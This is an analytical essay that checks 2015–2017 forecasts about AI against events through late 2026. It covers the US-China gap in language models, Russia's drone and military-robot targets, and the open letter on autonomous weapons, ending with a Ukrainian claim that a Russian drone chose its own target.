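In 2017, people often used "AI" to mean face and speech recognition, and China could reasonably claim to lead in both. Schmidt and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison reported in *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, a Belfer Center essay from around 2020, that Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international face-recognition contest in 2018. The Chinese company iFlytek regularly beat Google and Microsoft in speech competitions, even in English.

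Large language models later decided the question. They learn to predict the next word across enormous amounts of text and gain other abilities as they grow. OpenAI published GPT-3, the first to attract wide attention, in June 2020. Huawei and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence followed with models of comparable size in the spring of 2021. China was therefore most of a year behind in the key technology, and matching GPT-3's size probably did not make those first models its equal.

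Private investment also favoured the United States by then. Allison and Schmidt reported that Chinese start-ups received half of the venture capital invested in AI in 2018 and American ones 40 percent. In 2020, according to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI was $23.6 billion in the United States and $9.9 billion in China. A forecast that extended the 2018 shares would have been badly wrong within two years.

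Schmidt's forecast that China would catch up by 2020 was wrong. China had caught up in some applications and in the number of papers, but "caught up" without a qualifier implies more than that. The plan's target of being "in step with globally advanced levels" is too vague to judge as met or missed.

### Language models and DeepSeek

Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, five weeks before the State Council released its plan. The plan mentions natural language understanding as one of many priorities, along with "swarm intelligence", in which many simple agents work together, and systems modelled on the brain. Chinese officials could hardly have known which line of research would be most successful.

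Allison and Schmidt misjudged what would determine success in AI. They wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power", and that China's huge stock of personal data made it the Saudi Arabia of the century's most valuable commodity. Records of payments and faces were of little use for language models, which learned mainly from public text and needed very large amounts of compute. But the essay also made a good conditional forecast, that China would have the advantage if the next decade was mostly about putting existing methods to use, and America would have it if there were new breakthroughs like deep learning. The breakthrough came, and American companies got most of the early benefit.

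*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) traces DeepSeek to a side project at a hedge fund. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI had previewed the first well-known model of that kind. R1 was open-weight, which means DeepSeek published the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware could run it. American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value.

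Investors were reacting mainly to how little compute the model had needed. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took about 3.5 × 10²⁶, nearly ninety times as many, yet the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's index of capability (139.3 and 138.7). The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because these figures leave out failed experiments and OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked. But R1 showed that a Chinese company could get near the frontier with much less compute than the leaders were using.

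Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think that changed in the summer of 2026 with GLM 5.3 from Z.ai and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, which can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

China's 2017 plan contributed less to the country's catch-up in AI than its fame suggests, because the catch-up came largely through start-ups that planners had not picked. Allison and Schmidt named five companies that the government had chosen as national champions: Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek and SenseTime. Alibaba makes some of the best Chinese models, but DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded only in 2023, and Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University. The state-backed university system did help all three start-ups by training most of their staff.

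### How many months behind?

Analysts usually express the gap in months. They take the best Chinese model on some date, find the American model that first reached the same score, and count the time between the two releases. Epoch AI has found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

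Chinese models still trailed American ones in late 2025, the year by which Schmidt had expected China to lead. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking both scored about 145, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154. Even OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored almost 147. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K2 Thinking to be the best Chinese model it had tested by then, but weaker than GPT-5 and even the older Claude Opus 4 at software engineering and hacking tasks.

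CAISI uses a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). CAISI converts ability into points so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's strongest model at the time, CAISI (2026) scored V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93 percent of the time.

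CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. DeepSeek's technical paper put the lag at three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

The difference depends mainly on whether the developer could have seen the test. V4 scored 97 percent on a public set of school mathematics problems, against 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Public questions can leak into training data, and developers tune their models on well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests, with open models eight to ten months behind on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. CAISI belongs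 to a government with an interest in the result, but it chose its tests in advance, and this independent analysis supports its findings.

The gap then narrowed during 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

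Kimi K3 came out in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of web-page coding. It was third in the world on the overall index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because four American companies had released new models, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The British and American institutes also found K3 well short of the best models at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5.

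The newest estimates, from autumn 2026, disagree widely. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Chinese models were only about 3 percent behind in performance after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The same analysts had put the gap at 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two to three years before DeepSeek to two to three months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months and blamed export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

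| Who estimated | What they compared | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | April 2026 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 and the frontier | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | June 2026 | 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open and closed models at hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
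| Zhang Yaqin | Chinese and American models | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | Chinese models and competitors | November 2026 | up to 9 months |

The gap looks smaller in percentages than in months because the best models' scores cluster near the top of most tests. A gap that stays constant in months can also widen in capability. When the length of task that AI can complete doubled every seven months, as it did in METR's early data, a follower seven months behind could handle tasks half as long as the leader could. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a follower with the same lag can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

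Some of China's progress also depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. A large second part would help explain why the gap has shrunk to months without closing, since a company that trains on the leader's answers has nothing left to copy once it catches up. Nobody has measured the two parts well enough to know how large the second is.

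### What the other measures show

Schmidt didn't specify what China would be "better than us" at. The table gives several measures for which comparable figures exist, with China's figure listed first in each pair.

| Measure | Around 2020 | Latest figures | China ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | Most of a year behind in language models | About seven months behind, 2023 to 2025 | No |
| AI papers | Ahead in journal citations, 2020 | 41 percent of top papers in Stanford's 2026 index | Yes |
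| AI patents | 2.5 times as many filings, 2018 | About 70 percent of all grants worldwide, 2023 | Yes, in number |
| Where top researchers work | 11 and 59 percent, 2019 | 28 and 42 percent, 2022 | No |
| Private investment | $9.9 billion and $23.6 billion, 2020 | $9.3 billion and $109.1 billion, 2024 | No |
| New industrial robots | 168,000 and 31,000, 2020 | 295,000 and 34,000, 2024 | Yes |

The figures for citations, patent grants and investment come from Stanford's AI Index. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the index published in April 2026 also counted 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, and put American private investment at $285.9 billion. The index compares the best models using a ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer. The American model led by only 2.7 percent in March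 2026, and the two countries have traded first place several times since early 2025, so the most generous version of Schmidt's second prediction would be that China would draw level by 2025.

Each of the measures on which China leads has a weakness. Allison and Schmidt warned that patents are not all equal in value. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the robot figures reflect the size and modernity of Chinese manufacturing more than how well it uses AI. But a US think tank's survey of 1,181 Chinese and American firms gave a very favourable picture of Chinese AI in the physical world, according to Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*.

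The investment gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the count leaves out Chinese state funds and the money that large companies in both countries spend from their own profits. The talent figures come from MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank that tracked the top fifth of authors at a leading machine-learning conference. The United States leads on talent, but China is gaining faster there than on any other measure in the table. By 2022 nearly half of these researchers had earned their first degree in China, and many worked for American companies.

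Open-weight models are the clearest Chinese success. In Epoch AI's data for 2025, the strongest Chinese open-weight models scored about 145, and the American model gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, scored about 140. Adoption was slower. CAISI noted that a month after release, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5 percent as many downloads as OpenAI's open models had at the same age. China Daily reported that by October 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models from many companies. OpenRouter's customers care a lot about price, so its rankings overstate the Chinese share of the whole market.

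Whether the 2025 forecast came true therefore depends on whose wording is used. Schmidt's version, that China would be better than the United States, was wrong, because American models led throughout the year and American companies had far more money and compute. The State Council's goal was a world-leading level in some technologies and applications, and China's open-weight models alone were enough to meet it. Schmidt's own assumption has held up better than the dates he repeated. The American lead lasted the five years he gave it, and China closed most of the gap quickly from 2023, but China had not drawn level by December 2026, so that forecast is partly right.

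China also appears to have met its targets for the size of its core AI industry. Estimates for 2020 range from about 150 billion to about 300 billion yuan, depending on the source. The industry ministry expected the figure to exceed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, which is three times the target for that year and more than the target for 2030. Passing the 2030 target five years early while China's best models trail suggests that the target measured something other than leadership. The government also decides which companies count as "core", so it can easily raise the figure. The definition of "related industries" is even looser, so it is impossible to tell whether China met the 5 trillion yuan target for them.

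### How Schmidt's own view changed

Around 2020 Schmidt and Allison called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" and thought it was on course to overtake the United States within the decade. They made an exception for business software, advanced semiconductors and quantum computing, where they expected the American lead to last. The exception for semiconductors was their most important point, but they didn't develop it because they considered compute less important than talent.

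By May 2024 Schmidt had reversed himself, telling an interviewer that the United States was two or three years ahead, which he called an eternity in his field. That December he said China had caught up remarkably in the previous six months. In May 2025 he and the researcher Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that China was level or pulling ahead in several technologies, including AI. A few months later they argued that American companies thought too much about human-level AI while China was putting existing AI to work. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Schmidt warned Europeans that they would come to rely on Chinese models unless they paid for open models of their own.

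His estimates seem to have followed the latest news and overshot each time. The largest gap Epoch AI gives for any point since 2023 is fourteen months, so "two or three years" was too long in 2024, although Zhang gives the same figure for the time before DeepSeek. A year later no Chinese model had passed the best American one on Epoch's index, so "pulling ahead" was too generous to China. Schmidt's view of the contest has improved. In 2017 he spoke as if one country would be ahead in AI as a whole, and since 2025 he has paid much more attention to who uses it.

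### What would decide 2030

Schmidt's third date and the State Council's deadline for its last goal have not yet arrived. That goal, for China to become the main centre of innovation, is demanding because it requires new ideas as well as good models. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China still needed more breakthroughs of its own, better high-end chips and advances in the basic design of AI systems. The State Council listed almost the same weaknesses in 2017.

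Compute is the easiest of these to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. US export controls account for part of the difference, and McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, credit the controls with helping to create the seven-month lead. But China may need American chips less by 2030. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which Gul reports was trained entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research institute, told China Daily that Chinese chips still run on several incompatible software systems, so developers lose time adapting their models to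 each one.

AI's contribution to AI research could instead widen the gap. CFR suggests this may already be happening because American companies use their own models to build the next ones. The effect would have to be large, and stay inside the leading companies, to decide the contest by 2030. Political choices matter too. If American companies slowed down for safety, the gap would close at the speed Chinese companies could manage without a stronger American model to learn from. Schaeffer and tilmanr want people to estimate that speed.

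China could also dominate without having the best model. Gul thinks China may never have one company that beats OpenAI or Anthropic at everything, but that many Chinese firms may each lead in something, as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has in video generation. In that case, sales and users would be the fairest test of whether China dominates "the industries of AI", in Schmidt's phrase. Chinese companies are far behind on sales. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by August 2026.

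## Russia: Putin's remark on AI leadership and the 30 percent robot target

In 2017 Russia had no AI companies to match those of the United States or China, but its president, Vladimir Putin, made the most quoted remark of the period about AI and power. He was giving an "open lesson" in Yaroslavl on 1 September, the first day of the school year. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) put the expected online audience at more than a million schoolchildren. Putin called AI the future of all humankind, warned of threats that were hard to predict, and said that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the ..."

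Some news outlets took this as a plan for Russia to dominate the world through AI. But Meyer (2017) pointed out in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* that Putin had called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly. He had also promised that if Russia led, it would share its know-how with the world, as it did with nuclear technology. He opened rather defensively, telling the children that other countries had larger populations and more advanced technology, and that Russia needed "qualitatively new advances" to keep its sovereignty. In that context, the famous sentence sounds more like worry about someone else's lead than a boast.

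Putin's remark cannot be scored as right or wrong because it sets no date for its prediction, and neither "leader" nor "ruler of the world" has a clear meaning. The United States leads in AI and does not rule the world, so a literal reader could call Putin wrong. A defender could reply that Putin meant a larger lead than the some months the United States has over China. A RAND commentary (2020) called the remark an exaggerated forecast. That is a fair judgment of its plausibility, but events have not refuted it.

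In the same lesson, Putin made a narrower prediction that is rarely quoted. According to AAP's *Putin* (2017), he said that drones would fight future wars, and that once one side's drones were destroyed by the other's, it would have "no other choice but to surrender". The first part is partly right, since drones do much of the killing in Ukraine, but soldiers still have to take and hold the ground. The second part has not been tested, because both armies replace lost drones by the thousand. His offer to share Russian know-how depended on Russia leading in AI, which has not happened.

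Putin has since made a more modest version of the claim. In April 2025 he called for AI in automated military command systems and said that whoever mastered such technologies first would have "greater advantages on the battlefield", according to T2COM (2025), the US Army command for training and modernization. But the war suggests that such advantages do not last long. CSR North-West (2026), a Russian think tank, estimates that a new drone technique stays useful for weeks or months, because both armies can buy the same civilian technology.

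### Musk's reply

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, responded to Putin's remark by writing on Twitter that he thought competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. This cannot be scored either, but for a different reason. Musk was ranking the possible causes of a war that has not happened, and even if it does happen, one war cannot show which cause was the most likely in 2017.

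Musk's post also implied that governments would compete for superiority in AI, and they have. This was more a description than a forecast, though, because Allen wrote only days later in CNN's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017) that the United States, China and Russia were already competing. No great powers have gone to war over AI so far. AI had no part in causing Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which began the largest European war since 1945.

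### Where the 30 percent figure came from

Allen and Chan reported in the Harvard study that Russia's Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinates the government and the arms industry, had approved a plan for 30 percent of Russian combat power to be remote-controlled or robotic by 2030. Other accounts give 2025, including 13D Research's *China, Russia and the U.S. are running neck-and-neck* (2017), an item about the Harvard study published within three months of it. The item also refers to "military equipment" instead of "combat power" and presents the government's goal as a forecast, stating that Russia "will make" the change.

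The 30 percent figure goes back at least to 4 January 2016, when the blog The Dragon's Tales published *Russia Aims to Have 30% of its Combat Power to be Robotic* (2016). The blogger seems to have copied the text from the trade publication Defense Update. The text gives the date as "ten years from now", and the headline gives 2025. *Russian Robotics* (Thomas, 2021) cites an August 2017 article in the Russian army's journal, in which S. Popov expected robots to reach 30 percent of the army's weapons and hardware by 2025. He is probably the Sergei Popov whom Sputnik's *Russian Army to Receive Next Generation Robots by 2025* (2016) identifies as the head of the defence ministry's robotics research centre.

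The ministry's robotics programme, approved in 2014, also ran to 2025, according to Sputnik's *Russia Approves Program to Develop Military Robots* (2014). Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military robots, told CNAS (2020) that the programme document is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the 30 percent target.

The 2030 date for the Russian target may come from a mix-up. *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021) quotes a Russian specialist who wrote in 2016 that the American armed forces expected robots to make up 30 percent of their combat vehicles by 2030. Somebody could easily have attached that date to the Russian plan, though nobody has shown that this happened. The evidence for 2025 is much better, so the target date has arrived.

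### Russian drones and robots since 2022

According to AFPC's *The Rise of Russia’s Hi-Tech Military*, Russia's armed forces had about 2,100 drones before the invasion, nearly all small, unarmed and short-range, and were due to receive about 300 more short-range drones a year. The first armed Russian drone entered service only in late 2020, according to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*.

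The numbers then grew enormously. Putin said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024. Most were cheap quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target by video feed, although some newer drones can finish the attack on their own. *Ukraine's intelligence reveals Russia's plans for missile and fighter jet output* (Tyshchenko, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believed Russia planned to build 79,000 Shahed drones in 2025. The Shahed is an Iranian design that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. The Ukrainians also expected almost 250 new T-90M tanks, about 1,100 other armoured vehicles, 365 artillery pieces and 57 fighter aircraft that year.

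In September 2025 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said that uncrewed systems carried out up to 80 percent of fire missions in Ukraine, according to Xinhua's *Russian official* (2025). He had reason to give a high figure, since he was promoting a new control system for drones. The figure is also a maximum, and it may include artillery strikes for which a drone only found the target. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gives a similar figure for losses, saying that drones account for up to 70 percent of the weapons and equipment lost in the war, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*. Even if the true share of fire missions were half Belousov's figure, it would be above 30 percent.

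The armed forces have also reorganised. In August 2024 Belousov ordered the creation of Rubicon, a centre that fights with drones, trains other units and works with developers, according to Long War Journal's *Russia announces plans to form Unmanned Systems Forces* (2024). Putin set up a separate branch for uncrewed systems in autumn 2025. The Estonians expect the reform to produce about 190 battalions, most of them flying drones.

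Ground robots have made much slower progress. Belousov said that the arms industry and volunteer groups delivered several hundred in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to step up number of ground-based robots in army* (2025), and he planned to deliver around ten times as many in 2025. The most common model at the front, the Kuryer, is a tracked, remote-controlled vehicle that carries up to 200 kilograms. Defence Blog's *New report tracks Russia’s growing combat ground robot fleet* describes research that put ground robots' share of Russian supply deliveries at about 0.2 percent. Ukraine began counting destroyed Russian ground robots in May 2026, starting at 1,306, according to Euromaidan Press. That is a combatant's claim, but it suggests that Russia now uses thousands of ground robots.

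### What "combat power" means

Whether Russia met its target depends on what one counts.

| Meaning of "30 percent of combat power" | Evidence | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fire missions | Up to 80 percent in 2025 | Met |
| Share of equipment losses that drones cause | Up to 70 percent | Met |
| Share of new weapons, by number | 79,000 Shahed drones planned for 2025, against about 1,800 new tanks, armoured vehicles, guns and fighters | Met |
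| Share of the vehicles that fight on the ground | Several hundred robots in 2024, mostly used for supply and engineering | Missed |

In military usage, combat power usually means the effect a force can have in battle, and by that meaning Russia far exceeded the target. Popov wrote instead about the share of robots in the army's weapons and hardware, which is harder to judge because it depends on whether a disposable drone costing a few hundred dollars counts as much as a tank. If planners in 2016 meant robotic tanks and fire-support vehicles, as Russian projects of the time suggest, the army is far short of 30 percent.

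Russian planners seem to use some other measure. Vadym Skibitskyi, the deputy head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said in September 2025 that Russia wanted to raise the share of uncrewed systems on the battlefield to 40 percent. If that is accurate, the planners cannot be counting fire missions, because the share Belousov gave for those was already twice as high. It is therefore impossible to say whether the target has been met. Using the Harvard study's date of 2030 would not help, because the interpretations of the target would still conflict.

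### The planned route and the actual one

Bendett (2017), in *Red Robots Rising*, described how Russia planned to robotize its forces. The defence ministry had taken control of a scattered field through its 2014 programme, a commission under the defence minister and an annual conference. The best-known products were heavy, armed ground vehicles. The Uran-9 weighed ten tonnes and carried a cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank rockets, and the Vikhr used the chassis of an infantry fighting vehicle. The most important air projects were large drones that could fly for many hours.

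Hardly any of this affected the war in Ukraine. The Uran-9 had already done badly in Syria, where its operators repeatedly lost contact with it. Most of the ground robots the army fielded between 2016 and 2021 were remote-controlled demonstrators, according to European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024). The drones that changed the war were civilian quadcopters, drones built in volunteer workshops, and drones based on an Iranian design.

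CSR North-West is unusually frank about this for a Russian organisation. It calls the semi-amateur drone production of 2022 a forced measure that made up for the regular structures not being ready. Mass supply followed in 2023, and by 2024 drones gave a lasting advantage. In 2025 jamming and other countermeasures made light drones less effective. It says technology used to pass from the arms industry to civilian firms and now passes the other way.

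Bendett anticipated part of this. He noted that Russia had used small, cheap drones in Syria and eastern Ukraine, which showed that such missions did not need the expensive systems of Western armies. He also warned that government offices with overlapping duties might get in each other's way. But like the Russian planners, he expected larger drones and uncrewed combat vehicles to be the next step. As a forecast, the 30 percent target was partly right at best, because the change came through wartime pressure and not through the programme.

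Russia still plans to build crewed weapons. Skibitskyi rejected claims that it would cut funding for heavy weapons to pay for drones, and said that its ten-year plans include tanks, warships and new long-range aircraft. *Red Star Rising* (Connolly, 2026) describes an arms industry that Russia has rebuilt without fundamentally modernising it. The government is also preparing more drone operators. According to the Estonians, it wants a million trained specialists and drone classes in 75 percent of schools by 2030. *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update July 25, 2025* (Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues, 2025) describes programmes that introduce schoolchildren to making and operating combat drones.

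### Russia's standing in AI

Russia has not become a leader in AI itself. Its main developers of language models are Yandex, the country's largest search company, and Sberbank, a state-controlled bank whose models are called GigaChat. Neither has produced a frontier model. Yandex said it started training one of its main 2025 models from the published parameters of Alibaba's Qwen, which is cheaper than training from scratch. In 2024, the British company Tortoise Media ranked Russia 31st of 83 countries in its Global AI Index, behind India and Brazil.

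A lack of computing power is probably the biggest obstacle. After the invasion, Western governments tightened limits on chip sales to Russia, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped making processors Russian firms had designed. Russia's own factories make chips of a kind that leading manufacturers first produced about twenty years ago. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, has said that the processors used to train AI models are the hardest hardware for Russia to replace.

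T2COM also blames capital flight and the departure of computing specialists. Russia's digital minister said at the end of 2022 that about 100,000 specialists, a tenth of the country's total, had left that year. Putin has repeatedly warned of a foreign monopoly in AI. The Associated Press reported that he called such a monopoly "unacceptable, dangerous and inadmissible" for Russia when he announced a new national AI strategy in 2023. But at the start of 2025 he ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI.

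Russia does better in the kinds of AI that help drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the Russian military rates its software for interpreting images and sound at 6 to 9 on a nine-point readiness scale, where 1 is a basic idea and 9 is a system proven in use. It rates its language software at only 1 to 3. CSIS attributes the difference to a deliberate focus on tools that are immediately useful in battle, in areas where the war supplies plenty of data. One Russian program turns drone video into targeting data and has cut the time from spotting a target to hitting it from hours to minutes.

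Even these drones rely on foreign parts. Bondar (2026) identified 705 components in captured or wrecked Russian drones that help to run AI, and more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Most were ordinary commercial electronics, which are much harder to keep out of Russia than data-centre chips. Ground robots depend mainly on Chinese parts, according to research described by Defence Blog. Sanctions have hurt Russia's chances of building a frontier model far more than they have hurt its drone production.

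In September 2017 Allen argued that Russia's weakness in AI should not reassure its rivals. He told Axios in *Russia, AI, and the future of war* that Russia had built a formidable force of hackers without ever leading in internet technology, and that AI-enhanced warfare would play to its strengths. His point about weakness has held up well, since Russia fields drones on a huge scale without a leading AI industry. Whether the technology favors Russia is doubtful for drones, because cheap civilian technology strengthened Ukraine at least as much, and Ukraine had far fewer soldiers and shells to begin with.

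## Autonomous weapons: the 2015 open letter

Researchers released the 2015 open letter on 28 July at an AI conference in Buenos Aires because they were worried about weapons that find and attack a target without a human pilot. Most of the drones that Russia and Ukraine use against each other do have a human pilot. According to Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015), an essay by campaigners for a ban, about 1,500 people had signed the letter by its release and more than 17,000 about a week later. The signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The count in the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has since reached 34,378.

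### What the signatories predicted

The 2015 open letter, which the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) reprints in full, described the deployment of autonomous weapons as feasible "within years, not decades". If any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, the signatories wrote, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Autonomous weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so they expected every significant military power to mass-produce them cheaply, making them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They expected the weapons to reach the black market, terrorists, dictators and warlords sooner or later, and thought them ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", but governments have not agreed to one.

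| Claim in the letter | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deployment feasible within years, not decades | Right |
| A global arms race if any major power pushes ahead | Partly right |
| Cheap, and mass-produced by all significant military powers | Partly right |
| Spread to black markets, terrorists and warlords | Not yet due |
| Use in assassinations and ethnic killing | Not yet due |

### Who chooses the target

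These verdicts depend on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The signatories meant a weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, such as an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet set criteria and kills them. They excluded cruise missiles, and also remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". A drone that steers itself into a tank is not an autonomous weapon under this definition if a soldier picked the tank.

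The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way. In a 2021 statement, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, it said that the user of such a weapon chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time and place of the attack.

| Degree of autonomy | Who or what chooses the target | Who or what completes the attack | Examples | Autonomous weapon? |
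|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Pilot | Pilot | Most small drones and ground robots in Ukraine | No |
| Fixed destination | Planner, before launch | Machine | Cruise missiles, most Shahed drones | No |
| Guided final approach | Operator, watching video | Software, even if the signal fails | Many newer drones in Ukraine | No |
| Search within an area | Software, within limits that people set | Software | Israel's Harpy | Yes |

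People set limits even on the weapons in the last row, by deciding where to send them and what they should look for. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, circles over an area for up to nine hours, waits for the signal of an air-defence radar and dives on the source. By the signatories' definition, then, autonomous weapons had existed for decades by 2015, and land mines arguably qualify too.

AI adds the ability to recognise people and vehicles by sight, which is much less reliable than recognising a radar. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, in an article that Rešlová reprints, pointed out that a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar, but an image-recognition system might mistake the child for a soldier. The letter's forecasts were new only where they concerned weapons of this kind.

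### Feasible within years

The first widely reported case came from Libya's civil war. In March 2020, forces of the UN-backed government, with Turkish support, broke out of Tripoli and pursued the retreating troops of rival commander Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts wrote a year later that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

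It remains unproven that a drone killed anyone autonomously in Libya. The panel had not claimed this, although headlines announced the first killing by a robot. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones chose targets by machine learning. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, replied that the Kargu-2 could be used that way but that outsiders did not know whether it had been. The fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so it is hard to tie any death to one weapon. The manufacturer, STM, advertised machine-learning algorithms for striking vehicles and people but denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

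The evidence from Ukraine is better, and it shows why armies want more autonomy. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last few hundred metres. Some units now fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. Others use software that follows a target once the operator locks on, so the drone completes the attack even if the signal fails.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government now at the think tank CSIS, that this kind of software raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An army needs almost seven drones for each hit at 15 percent, and fewer than two at 75 percent. An army short of drones or pilots would find the software very hard to give up.

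In these attacks a person still chose the target. Bondar's CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukrainian systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. In March 2025, Bondar told Nover for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not on the battlefield yet. A *New York Times Magazine* article from the end of that year, reposted as *Ukranian Drones*, described drones with new autonomous features in daily combat. The article called one type, the Bumblebee, semiautonomous, and its manufacturer said it had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025.

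On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone flying toward a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), a Norwegian report based on *The New York Times*. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found a commercial Nvidia processor and unencrypted object-recognition software.

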